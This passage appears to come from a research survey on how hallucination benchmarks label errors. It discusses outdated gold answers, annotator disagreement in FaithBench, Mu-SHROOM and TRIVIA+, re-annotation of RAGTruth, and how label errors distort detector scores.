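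A benchmark can also generate new questions for every test, as HalluLens does with its 5,000 short questions. This helps keep the questions out of training data. When annotators checked 250 of the generated gold answers against the source text, 97.2% were correct. Scores were stable across three sets of questions, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point in the hallucination rate. However, the questions still come from the same 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so they may not test new facts.

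### Scoring the date as well as the answer

Kim, Wang and colleagues generate their questions from databases that record when each fact started and stopped being true. A row might give a country, an office, the holder's name, and the start and end of the term. A program turns the row into a database query, which GPT-4o rewrites as a question, such as which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The gold answers update automatically when the database is updated.

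The TDBench benchmark scores the answer and checks the dates in the model's explanation. A reply that correctly names the king of Sweden but gives the wrong year for his accession passes on the answer and fails on the date. On average, models gave wrong dates in 21.7% of cases despite a correct answer. A labeller who compares only the name with a one-word reference answer would miss these errors.

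The method still depends on careful records. TDBench treats a president as current if the row has no end date, so if a term has ended but nobody has entered the date, the gold answer will be outdated. GPT-4o translated the queries into questions accurately 91.5% of the time, so some questions don't match their answers. Many facts, such as whether kindergarten matters, don't fit into a table with start and end dates.

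### Events after the cutoff

Some benchmarks deliberately include questions about events that a model can't have seen in training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses 1,713 questions, about seven for each week, to estimate when a model's training data end. Its prompt instructs the model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A judge rates each answer's accuracy, relevance and agreement with the gold answer, but the benchmark uses only the agreement rating. It identifies refusals separately. An answer that was true until the event and one that the model invented would both score zero.

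Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, asked models to judge 2,801 news items published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, along with a negated version of each. Under the strict measure, a model is right only if it accepts the real item and rejects the negated one. They report that models hallucinate in 57.33% of cases on post-cutoff news.

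Llama-3-8B's low score on news from after its cutoff may have little to do with the cutoff. It judged 21% of those pairs correctly, but only 26% of the pairs on news from 2016 to 2020, well before the cutoff. Guessing at random on each item would get 25% of pairs right. The model seems to have had trouble with the task at any date, and the two sets of news also came from different sources. Denying a real event because the training data end too early is a different mistake from guessing, but both are labelled "hallucination".

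### A separate label for stale answers

At least one benchmark labels outdated answers separately from other errors. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collects 512 medical questions whose accepted answers have changed and scores each model against both the outdated and the latest answers. It also reports how often each model gives the outdated answer. Llama 3.3's F1 score was 7.4 points higher against the latest answers than against the outdated ones, the largest difference among the models tested. Because the models choose from a fixed set of answers, some answers counted as outdated may be wrong guesses that happen to match.

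The study of Wikidata histories by Elbadry and colleagues also separates answers that were current at the model's cutoff from those that were already out of date. Both schemes are narrow, as one covers medical conclusions and the other covers mainly office-holders.

Some broader benchmarks use error categories that come close to "outdated knowledge" but also cover other errors. *HALoGEN* (2025), which evaluated about 150,000 outputs from 14 models, sorts errors by whether the model probably recalled its training data incorrectly, repeated a mistake in the data or fabricated something. An outdated fact would presumably fall into the second group, together with myths that were never true. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* classifies failures by cause, and uses the label "distraction" when a model answers correctly from the right pages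 alone but fails when the pages from its original search are added. This label covers both outdated answers copied from old pages and mistakes prompted by irrelevant pages.

FreshQA's categories describe how quickly the answer to a question changes, not whether a particular wrong answer used to be true. A labeller can establish that only by comparing the answer with earlier gold answers. If SelfAware's maintainers replaced "China" with "India" as the gold answer, "India" would be correctly marked right, but "China" and "Brazil" would both be marked wrong with no distinction between them. If they also kept "China" on record with the dates when it was correct, a labeller could mark "China" as outdated and "Brazil" as a different kind of error.

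## Annotation studies: where people disagree about inference and invention

People can disagree about what follows from a reference, even when it is accurate and current. Researchers try to settle this in advance by giving annotators written guidelines. Chen and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines for TRIVIA+, and Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote a shorter set for people labelling summaries in *FaithBench*. Both teams define hallucination by faithfulness, but they treat inference differently.

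### From logical consequence to guesswork

A claim can go beyond the wording of a source in several ways. It may be a strict logical consequence, which must be true if the source is. It may be a conclusion that most readers would draw from the source but that could still be false. It may combine several sentences or rely on background knowledge. Or it may be a guess stated as fact, which is compatible with the source but has no basis in it.

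The table shows both sets of guidelines applied to the invented museum notice, which lists the opening days as Tuesday to Sunday, the adult price as 120 kroner and the location as Bergen. "Benign" is the FaithBench label for a hallucination that readers would find acceptable.

| Kind of claim | Example | TRIVIA+ | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict logical consequence | The museum is open on Saturdays. | supported | consistent |
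| typical reader's conclusion | It is closed on Mondays. | supported, as a conclusion reached by reasoning | probably benign |
| combination of sentences | An adult who visits on a Sunday pays 120 kroner. | supported | consistent |
| background knowledge | The museum is in Norway. | unclear: annotators may look up general concepts, but not specific events, dates or people | benign |
| guess stated as fact | It closes on Mondays for cleaning. | not mentioned | unwanted |

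Maynez and colleagues accepted anything a reader could infer from the document, so they would pass the first three claims and perhaps the fourth, but the guess fails under every guideline.

Combining sentences is harder when the source is a set of fragments. One article in the TRIVIA+ guidelines breaks off just after reporting that the US water polo team scored on three of its extra-player shots. The answer adds that the team had five such attempts. The article mentions five US goals in the whole match, so an annotator could easily connect the two numbers. The correct label under the guidelines is "not mentioned", because the article never gives the number of extra-player attempts. Bao and colleagues describe a more obvious failure, in which a passage mentioned a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album of the same name by James Taylor, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was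 on the album.

The two teams differ most on background knowledge. If a passage mentions "President Biden" and the summary calls him "Joe Biden", Bao and colleagues label the first name benign because they assume most people know it. The TRIVIA+ guidelines don't allow Pete Docter's job title when the article omits it, and presumably wouldn't allow "Joe" either.

The TRIVIA+ rule is also hard to apply consistently. In a worked example about the Battle of Gettysburg, Chen and colleagues accept "the turning point of the Civil War", although the excerpt they print mentions only "the war". They reject "over 50,000 casualties" in the same answer because the excerpt gives no number. Both details are true, and a reader would need outside knowledge to confirm either.

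### Benign and questionable content in FaithBench

Bao and colleagues collected summaries of 75 passages by ten language models, 750 summaries in all. They favoured passages for which existing detectors disagreed about many of the summaries. Eleven annotators, many of whom had published research on hallucination, marked suspicious spans, and two or three of them read each summary. They could give a span one of three labels:

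- *Benign*: clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or welcome it.
- *Questionable*: not clearly a hallucination, because people might classify it differently.
- *Unwanted*: clearly a hallucination and not benign. The passage either contradicts the claim, or gives no basis for it and the claim is not factual.

A summary without any marked spans is "consistent".

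The distinctions between these labels are fine. Turning "last August" into "the August of last year", or a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes into "almost 3 hours", counts as questionable. Concluding that a university has a diverse student body from figures on minorities and international students counts as benign, as does calling *Finding Dory* a film when the passage mentions only its directors and screenwriters. But when a passage from February 2020 reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries, and a summary called them cases of "the disease", the annotators labelled this unwanted, explaining that a reader could not infer it with certainty. A reader can't be certain from the passage that *Finding Dory* is a film either, and in both cases the missing fact is common knowledge.

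The definitions also overlap. Suppose a passage says that water has a smell and the summary calls water odourless. The summary's claim is unwanted because it contradicts the passage, but an annotator could reasonably call it benign because world knowledge supports it.

To measure agreement, the team gave each summary the worst label an annotator had assigned to any part of it. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.749 for consistent against unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 when they merged benign with consistent and made questionable the third category. Low agreement on "questionable" is unsurprising, because annotators who use it are predicting that other people will disagree, and two annotators who are each sure of opposite answers would not choose it.

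The annotators first worked independently, and alpha in that round could be as low as 0. In a second round they discussed their disagreements, with encouragement to keep their judgments if they were confident, and agreement rose sharply. The published values appear to come from after the discussion, so they probably overstate how well experts agree when each works alone.

Annotators can agree closely without discussing their labels if the errors are easy to find. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.83 between two native speakers who labelled the data independently. But they had trained for the task, and they saw each original text next to a version that the researchers had edited to contain an error, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answer has no original to compare it with.

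Bao and colleagues define hallucination to include benign content, but when they score detectors, they count benign summaries as acceptable and questionable ones as hallucinated. A detector that follows their definition therefore produces false positives on benign summaries.

### Soft labels in Mu-SHROOM

Another way to record doubt is to count annotators' votes. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes an early competition for hallucination detectors that used the majority vote as the correct label. The organizers found that hallucinations were "not consensual" among their annotators, but warned that a larger pool might have agreed more clearly. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes the next competition, Mu-SHROOM, which covered 14 languages and also recorded the share of votes.

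If *k* of *n* annotators mark a piece of text as hallucinated, its *soft label* is *k*/*n*. If more than half mark it, its *hard label* is "hallucinated". According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), the competition scored detectors against both. For soft labels it used a rank correlation, which is high if the detector gives higher scores to text that more people marked. For hard labels it used *intersection over union*, the number of characters that both the detector and the labels mark, divided by the number that either marks.

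Suppose six people check the answer "The museum opened in 1968 with fifty rooms", when the museum actually opened in 1974 with one room. All six mark the year. Four also notice the second error, but two of them mark only "fifty" and the other two mark "with fifty rooms".

| Text | Annotators who marked it | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in | 0 | 0 | acceptable |
| 1968 | 6 | 1.00 | hallucinated |
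| with | 2 | 0.33 | acceptable |
| fifty | 4 | 0.67 | hallucinated |
| rooms | 2 | 0.33 | acceptable |

The 0.33 for "rooms" comes from disagreement about how much text to mark, not from doubt about the facts. The 0.67 for "fifty" could mean that two people missed the error or that they believed the claim, and the score would be the same either way. A detector that marks "1968" and "fifty rooms" has found both errors, but its intersection over union is only 9/15, or 0.60, because it marks six extra characters.

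Annotators agreed even less in a later competition on answers about images. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, report that 80–86% of the characters marked as hallucinated, depending on the language, had been marked by only one of the three annotators. Inference was one source of inconsistency. Some models correctly worked out where a photograph was taken, but annotators labelled the location a hallucination because nothing in the picture explicitly showed it. Annotators were also inconsistent about whether to mark correct descriptions of wrongly identified objects.

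### Correcting answers instead of marking them

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, tried to avoid arguments about boundaries by having people correct the answers. They recruited 40 participants, each of whom rewrote 15 of the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM. Four people rewrote each answer, two using Google and two using GPT-4o. Any text that a participant deleted counted as a hallucination.

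The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that count as hallucinated at three levels of agreement.

| Agreement required | Original marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |

Rewriting found more at every level, and requiring unanimity removed far less of what it found. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps annotators focused and makes them more consistent. That may be right, but the two groups of annotators differed in more than their method. The original annotators could consult only Wikipedia, and there were up to six of them per answer, compared with four for rewriting. A smaller group is more likely to be unanimous, even if its members are no more careful.

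Rewriting can also remove true statements. In the team's example, a model wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added, correctly, that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant corrected the title and deleted the sentence about the prize because it no longer belonged in the answer, so the method counts that sentence as hallucinated.

Average agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original marking. For each token, the team used

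*a* = 1 − *k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

which is the share of pairs of annotators who treated the token the same way, without a correction for chance. With six annotators, this can't go below 0.4, the value for a three-three split. An average of 0.462 would therefore mean that people were close to evenly divided on almost every token, which seems unlikely for whole answers. The figure may cover only the text that somebody had marked, which would exaggerate the advantage of rewriting.

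### More votes where TRIVIA+ annotators disagree

The TRIVIA+ annotators chose one of four labels for each sentence:

- *Supported*: the article supports the sentence.
- *Contradicted*: the article conflicts with it.
- *Not mentioned*: the article neither confirms nor refutes it.
- *Supplementary*: the text does not pertain to the question, as in "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". Annotators could use this label only if no other applied.

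A true addition such as the Gettysburg casualty figure belongs under "not mentioned", even though "supplementary" sounds like the label for it. Sentences labelled "supported" or "supplementary" count as faithful, and those labelled "not mentioned" or "contradicted" count as unfaithful. When two labels seemed equally good, annotators were supposed to prefer "contradicted" to any other label and "not mentioned" to "supported", so a doubtful inference tends to count against the answer.

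The first round added annotators, up to a total of six, when the first two disagreed. This concentrates effort on disputed sentences, but it can't correct a mistake that the first two share. Such mistakes seem to have been fairly common. Labels on which the first two agreed were right 89% of the time, so about one in nine was wrong without triggering another vote. If two annotators with the average accuracy of 77% made mistakes independently, both would be right 59% of the time and both wrong 5% of the time, so the labels they agreed on would be right at least 92% of the time. The figure should have been well above 92%, because with four labels to choose from, independent mistakes would often have produced different labels. Some sentences probably misled both annotators in the same way.

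### Errors that the first annotators missed

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, looked for errors of this kind in 541 chatbot responses to medical questions. Twenty first-pass annotators, who were AI researchers, medical students and medical professionals, checked the responses section by section. Two or more annotators checked each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. The annotators disagreed on 402 of these sections and unanimously found an error in only six.

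The team then had GPT-5 judge the same sections and sent 834 of them for adjudication. These included the 402 disputed sections and 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged. A group of general practitioners and a group of online workers who had passed a test of fact-checking skills separately adjudicated all 834. The doctors found errors in 692 and the fact-checkers in 596.

An individual first-pass annotator found only about 20% of the errors, measured against either group's verdicts. The missed errors were not all trivial. In 35% of their initial judgements, the doctors found an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. When first-pass annotators did flag something, they were right 87% of the time according to the doctors and 75% according to the fact-checkers.

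Medical professionals did worst in the first pass, finding 11–12% of the errors, compared with 22–23% for students and 35–37% for AI researchers. Students and researchers had to find at least one source for each response, while professionals could rely on what they already knew. The groups labelled different sections, so these results are only weak evidence that looking things up caused the gap.

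These omissions can make a good detector look useless. When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against only the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, its precision was 2%, because almost everything it flagged had been labelled correct. Against the adjudicated labels, its precision was 90%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5's own flags determined which sections the adjudicators saw. In new runs of GPT-5 and a Gemini model, which had not contributed to the selection, median precision was 81–83% and median recall was 59–74%.

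Two features of the study probably inflate the number of missed errors. First, first-pass annotators were told not to verify citations, but the doctors' instructions included nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. Adjudicators attached comments about citations to about a fifth of the sections with errors, although many of those sections had other problems. Second, the doctors saw earlier reviewers' comments. Doctors who had found no error or needed to do more research were then asked for a judgement "assuming the comments are correct". About 20% of all the doctors' judgements changed to an error only at this step, so they depend on comments that the doctors did not have to check. On the other hand, the study counts a section as correct if neither the annotators nor GPT-5 flagged it, so it may leave out errors that both missed.

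Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an older medical dataset. Doctors confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 reported but the original annotators had not marked, though under a broader definition of error than the annotators had used.

The adjudicators sometimes disagreed. Two doctors reviewed 114 of the sections and disagreed on 19%, and two fact-checkers reviewed 203 and disagreed on 33%. Most of these sections had errors, so two reviewers would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05 for the doctors, and the published counts give about 0.15 for the fact-checkers.

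The yes-or-no label can also hide disagreement. One chatbot response claimed that people with cystic fibrosis need 200–300% of the usual calories and also misdescribed several products. A fact-checker and a doctor both labelled the response an error, but they disagreed about the calorie figure. The fact-checker relied on a hospital leaflet that recommends 30–50% extra for many teenagers, while the doctor wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake.

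### Oversight, unclear guidelines and differences in judgement

Annotators can disagree for at least three reasons. The first is oversight, when someone misses an error that they would acknowledge once shown it. One doctor found nothing wrong with a section that listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools. After reading GPT-5's objection, the doctor wrote, "I was initially wrong", and explained that the disease usually affects a part of the gut too far along to interfere with fat absorption.

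Unclear guidelines are a second cause of disagreement. In the Chinese rewriting study, the question and the answer spelled a director's name with different characters. Some participants corrected the spelling and others left it alone, because nobody had told them whether a variant transliteration was an error. In the same answer, one participant failed to correct a film that the other three had changed, which looks like an oversight. A soft label records only how many people objected, so it can't distinguish unclear guidelines from an oversight.

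The third cause is a real difference in judgement. A chatbot's answer included the claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue. A fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major clinics and called the claim a fabrication. A doctor accepted long-term fatigue as a possible complication. They may have disagreed about whether a claim's absence from clinic websites is evidence against it. Better medical evidence might still show that one of them was wrong.

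To tell the causes apart, a study would need the same people to label the same answers more than once, with one change at a time:

1. Annotators label the answers independently and write down their reasons.
2. They see the passages and evidence that others cited, but not how many people voted each way. A changed label suggests an oversight.
3. The researchers clarify the rule that caused the dispute, and the annotators label the answers again. A change at this point suggests that the guidelines were unclear.
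4. Any disagreement that remains is probably a difference in judgement.

People sometimes change their minds out of deference, so the second step should include a few objections that the researchers know to be wrong.

None of these studies follows the whole procedure. FaithBench comes closest, with independent labels, written reasons and a second round, but its discussion mixed new evidence with arguments about definitions. Sadi and colleagues' raters agreed fully on hedging only after rereading the definitions. They had probably understood the rule differently at first, though rereading also let them correct slips. TRIVIA+ only adds more votes. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design can't separate simple mistakes from true disagreement, and suggest another round of adjudication on their released data.

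### One final label or the spread of votes

Software has to either show an answer or withhold it, and precision and recall both require a yes or a no, so one final label is practical. The medical study provides a better argument for one, because if most annotators overlook most errors, the share who mark a claim is weak evidence of whether it is wrong. A dangerous mistake that one person in five noticed and a sound inference that one in five rejected both get a soft label of 0.2, but an adjudicator who looks at the evidence can tell them apart.

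The argument for keeping the spread of annotators' labels is that a majority vote treats a three-two split like a unanimous decision and gives no credit to a detector that sides with the two. Ehsan and colleagues offer some evidence that the splits are not random. They had five models mark hallucinations in the answers about images. On average, 0.11 of the three human annotators had marked a character that no model marked, and 2.07 had marked a character that all five models marked.

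This shows that people and models tend to flag the same text, but not that the disputed text is ambiguous. More annotators mark obvious errors than subtle ones, even if they would all agree on the subtle ones once somebody pointed them out. The models were also trained on other labels from the same dataset, so they may have learned the annotators' habits.

Separate categories also let readers decide for themselves what counts as hallucination, which a single yes-or-no label does not. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 61% of summaries if unwanted and questionable content counts, and in 83% if benign content counts too. The figures for GPT-4o were 53% and 67%. Someone who wants a readable summary may prefer the first count, while a lawyer who needs every statement to come from the document may prefer the second.

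The best way to record annotators' judgements seems to depend on the kind of claim. Evidence can usually settle whether "1968" is the wrong year, so an adjudicated label is more useful there than a record of who missed the error. For "closed on Mondays", the votes and the reasons behind them are worth keeping, because the right label depends on how much inference the user wants to allow. A dataset can publish both the adjudicated label and the individual votes. The votes can also be used in training, as when Chen and colleagues used dissenting votes to build deliberately noisy labels.

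The spread of labels from a few annotators gives only limited evidence of how much people disagree. If half of all potential annotators would reject an inference, three chosen at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time, and six would be unanimous about 3% of the time.

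## Re-annotation: what second readings of published datasets found

Rereading the answers is the only way to find errors that every annotator missed. Several teams have reread widely used datasets, usually with language models choosing which labels to recheck, and every team changed many labels. But a changed label may correct an oversight or reflect a different labelling rule, and the number of changes doesn't show which.

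### RAGTruth's original guidelines

*RAGTruth* is the most useful case because three teams have labelled answers from it. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the dataset from 17,790 answers by six language models. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages, summarized news articles, or described a restaurant or bar from a data record and customer reviews. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the hallucinated spans in each answer, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. In the final labels, 43.1% of the answers had at least one marked span.

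The guidelines divide hallucinations into four types.

| Type | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| evident conflict | The restaurant's record gives "false" for reservations. | It takes reservations. |
| subtle conflict | A reviewer found the place crowded. | It is in a crowded area. |
| evident baseless information | The record gives "true" for takeout. | It offers takeout and delivery. |
| subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

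This is a faithfulness rule, so it also covers true additions. If an answer includes a local officer's name that isn't in the article, the annotators mark the name even if it may be correct. Niu and colleagues give two reasons for this. A model's knowledge can be outdated, and applications that retrieve documents usually instruct the model not to add facts of its own.

Marked spans that may be true also carry an extra tag, so that users with a different labelling rule can remove them. The tag covers 1,928 of the 14,289 spans (13.5%), with shares of 28.9% for question answering, 9.8% for business descriptions and 8.4% for summaries. Someone who wants labels for factual correctness could therefore drop more than a quarter of the marked spans in question answering, although the tag does not confirm that those spans are true.

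A second tag covers empty fields in the business records. An empty field means it is unknown whether, say, the bar has Wi-Fi, but models often treated it as a "no". The annotators marked the resulting statements as hallucinations. These make up 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in this task, so its hallucination count there depends heavily on the convention of marking them.

The treatment of inference is less clear. The definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details", so an inference counts as a hallucination. But when Niu and colleagues prompted language models to detect hallucinations, they defined baseless information as content that is neither substantiated by the source nor inferred from it. A model following this prompt could reasonably accept "cooked onions", which the annotators marked as a hallucination.

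The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers. If each marked about 43% of the answers, kappa is roughly 0.83.

### RAGTruth++ and RAGTruth-Enhance

The first relabelling, Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*), covers 408 answers from the question-answering and summary tasks. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators reviewed the answers independently and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

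The 408 answers originally had 0.21 marked spans each, compared with an average of 0.43 for these two tasks across the whole dataset. A large multiple is easier to reach from such a low starting count, so the tenfold increase is not a good estimate for the rest of RAGTruth.

Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test portion, covering all three tasks, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. Like the original annotators, they labelled by faithfulness. A language model first checked each answer against its original annotation and flagged 1,546 apparent mismatches. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and discussed their differences, which left fewer than 0.5% in dispute. The other 1,129 answers kept their original labels.

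The paper's own check of 70 of those 1,129 answers found more than 98% correctly labelled, which probably means one error. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%, or nearly 90 wrong labels among the unreviewed answers.

The paper gives 1,546 both as the number of flagged cases and as the number in which the new annotation differs from the old one. Taken literally, this means the two authors never judged the original annotation right and the model wrong. The model may have been that accurate, the authors may have deferred to it, or the paper may use one figure for two different counts.

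Of the 1,546 answers, 676 had no marked span before re-annotation and at least one afterwards. The rest already counted as hallucinated, so additional spans would not change their yes-or-no labels. Yu and colleagues put the new total of hallucinated answers at 1.68 times the original. If few answers lost their hallucinated label, the total rose from about 990 to about 1,670, or from 37% to 62% of the dataset.

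### Oversights or a stricter rule?

Yu and colleagues added 3,540 spans and sorted all but 366 of them into four patterns. They give one example of each pattern, so readers can consider whether the 2024 guidelines already covered it.

| Pattern | New spans | Source | Answer | Under the 2024 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsupported generalization | 1,367 | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria. | Turkey is "a common route to Syria". | debatable |
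| numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 100 people fell ill: 95 passengers and 5 crew. | 100 passengers and 5 crew fell ill. | hallucination |
| inference stated as fact | 621 | A fraternity that sued for defamation would have to establish damages. | It cannot demonstrate financial harm. | hallucination |
| prior knowledge interference | 286 | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe". | The plaintiff is "John Doe". | hallucination |

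The passenger count and the plaintiff's name are plain oversights. The original guidelines mention incorrect numbers and misspelled names as typical evident conflicts.

The fraternity example is also an oversight, despite the name of its category. The source discusses whether the fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone*, but the answer treats the question as settled. The answer also claims that the fraternity's ability to sue is limited because it is not a public figure, which reverses the source's reasoning. No reader could derive either statement from the article. Some of the 621 spans in this category may be sound conclusions that a strict rule rejected, like "closed on Mondays", but the only published example is a legal error.

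The remark about Turkey is harder to classify. Many readers would conclude that the easiest way into a country is a common one, although it doesn't have to be. The 2024 definition of subtle baseless information is broad enough to include such a conclusion, so the later team may just have applied the same rule more strictly than annotators who had six answers to read on each page.

If each example is typical of its pattern, about half of the new spans (1,807) correct oversights, 39% are debatable and 10% are unclassified. This is a rough guess based on four examples selected for the paper. For a better estimate, people trained on the 2024 guidelines would need to label a random sample of the new spans mixed with unmarked text, without knowing which was which.

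### How missed hallucinations distort a detector's score

Suppose that annotators mark 200 of 1,000 answers as hallucinated and overlook 100 more. A perfect detector flags all 300. The labels confirm only 200 of these, so its measured precision is 200/300, or 0.67. Its recall is 1, and its F1 is

2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.80

The table compares it with two detectors that make no false accusations but find fewer hallucinations.

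| Detector | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags all 300 hallucinations | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| flags only the 200 marked ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| flags 150 of the marked ones | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The perfect detector ranks last, below even the one that finds only half of the hallucinations, because the annotators noticed every hallucination in that half.

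In general, if the labels miss a share *m* of the hallucinations and make no other mistakes, a perfect detector has

measured precision = 1 − *m*  and  measured F1 = 2(1 − *m*) / (2 − *m*)

If the RAGTruth-Enhance labels are right, the original labels miss about 40% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth's test portion (*m* ≈ 0.40). A detector that reproduced the RAGTruth-Enhance labels exactly would have an F1 of only about 0.75 against the original ones, lower than the 0.787 that Niu and colleagues report for a model trained on RAGTruth's own annotations. In their tests, GPT-4-turbo, used as a detector, had a recall of 0.979 but a precision of 0.469. Some of its apparent false alarms were probably hallucinations that the annotators had missed.

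Relabelling can also make hallucinations so common that a detector scores well by flagging every answer. With 62% of answers labelled hallucinated, such a detector has a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. The best rival detector that Yu and colleagues tested on RAGTruth-Enhance, a commercial system from Vectara, scored lower, with an F1 of 0.724. Their own detector, RT4CHART, reached 0.845. When they replaced its underlying model with a stronger one, GLM-4.7, recall rose to 0.992 but precision fell to 0.663, so it flagged more than nine answers in ten.

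Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth-Enhance and also built RT4CHART, the detector that scored best on it. The labels and the detector follow the same strict rule, and a language model helped to produce both, so they may share mistakes. The results on RAGTruth++ are better evidence, because Yu and colleagues didn't choose those labels. RT4CHART led there by even more, with an F1 of 0.776 against Vectara's 0.424, so favourable labels can't be the whole explanation. At the threshold Vectara recommends, its detector had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.269, so a threshold that flagged more answers might have narrowed the gap.

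### From votes to labels in SummEval and QAGS-C

Readers can also disagree with a published label because of the way it combines several people's votes. SummEval and QAGS-C are two collections of news summaries that researchers often use through TRUE, a benchmark that converts 11 datasets to a common yes-or-no format. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, describe the two conversions:

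- In SummEval, three experts rate each summary's consistency with the article from 1 to 5. The summary counts as consistent only if all three give it a 5.
- In QAGS-C, three annotators answer yes or no for each sentence, and the majority decides. The summary counts as consistent only if every sentence passes.

One objection is therefore enough to fail a summary in SummEval, but not in QAGS-C. Suppose that each annotator independently objects to a sound one-sentence summary 10% of the time. SummEval's rule would label it a hallucination 27% of the time and QAGS-C's rule 3% of the time. If the summary instead contains an error that each annotator notices 60% of the time, SummEval's rule would catch it 94% of the time and QAGS-C's rule 65% of the time. SummEval's rule thus mislabels more sound summaries but misses fewer errors, even when the annotators are equally careful.

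*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) combines the same SummEval ratings differently, by taking the median of the three expert scores. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 then gets the top score, whereas TRUE labels it a hallucination.

### Reopening only the conflicts

Atasoy and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 1,600 summaries in SummEval and all 235 in QAGS-C for hallucinations. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted a hallucinated phrase if it found one. A case could go to adjudication if the two models and the original label did not all agree. There were 41 such cases in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval, and the team reviewed the first 100 of those in SummEval.

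Two of the authors reconsidered each case, working from their own understanding of hallucination. The table shows how often they overturned the original label.

| Who disagreed with the original label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| only Gemini | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| only GPT | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| total | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

On QAGS-C, GPT's measured accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks can understate how well models detect hallucinations. Some of the original labels are surely wrong, but three features of the study favour the models.

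The team re-examined only the summaries where the two models and the original label did not all agree. If both models repeated an annotator's mistake, the mistake stayed in the labels and both models were marked correct. Even careless adjudication would have raised the models' scores. All three verdicts agreed on 194 of the 235 QAGS-C summaries, so each model was marked correct on those. If the adjudicators had tossed a coin for each of the other 41, each model would have been right on about half of them on average, for an accuracy of 91.3%. GPT scored slightly below that and Gemini clearly above it, so only Gemini's improvement is larger than the procedure would produce by chance.

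The adjudicators also saw the models' reasons and quoted phrases. Such notes can persuade people as well as inform them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled text for subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. For some categories, models' F1 scores were up to 0.56 higher against the assisted labels than against labels from unassisted workers.

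This influence may explain why the adjudicators agreed with the models more often when the models reported a hallucination. They agreed in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported one in a summary labelled consistent, but in only 27 of the 40 where both models found nothing wrong with a summary labelled hallucinated. A quoted phrase gives a reader something definite to object to, whereas "none" does not. In the other 13 cases, the adjudicators kept the original label, which shows that annotators sometimes notice errors that two models miss.

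Finally, if the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the label. The five votes were the two adjudicators' labels, the two models' labels and the original label. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label won, even against the original. This vote can have settled only a few cases, because the adjudicators initially disagreed on just 5 QAGS-C summaries and 17 SummEval summaries.

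The SummEval scores are also inconsistent. Atasoy and colleagues reviewed 100 conflicts and used them to estimate results for the other 142. They report that GPT, Gemini and the new label all agree on about 92.4% of summaries, but that GPT's accuracy is 91.0% and Gemini's is 90.7%. A model is correct whenever all three agree, so its accuracy can't be lower than the rate of three-way agreement. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, and the QAGS-C figures are safer to use.

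### Experts who did not see the models' verdicts

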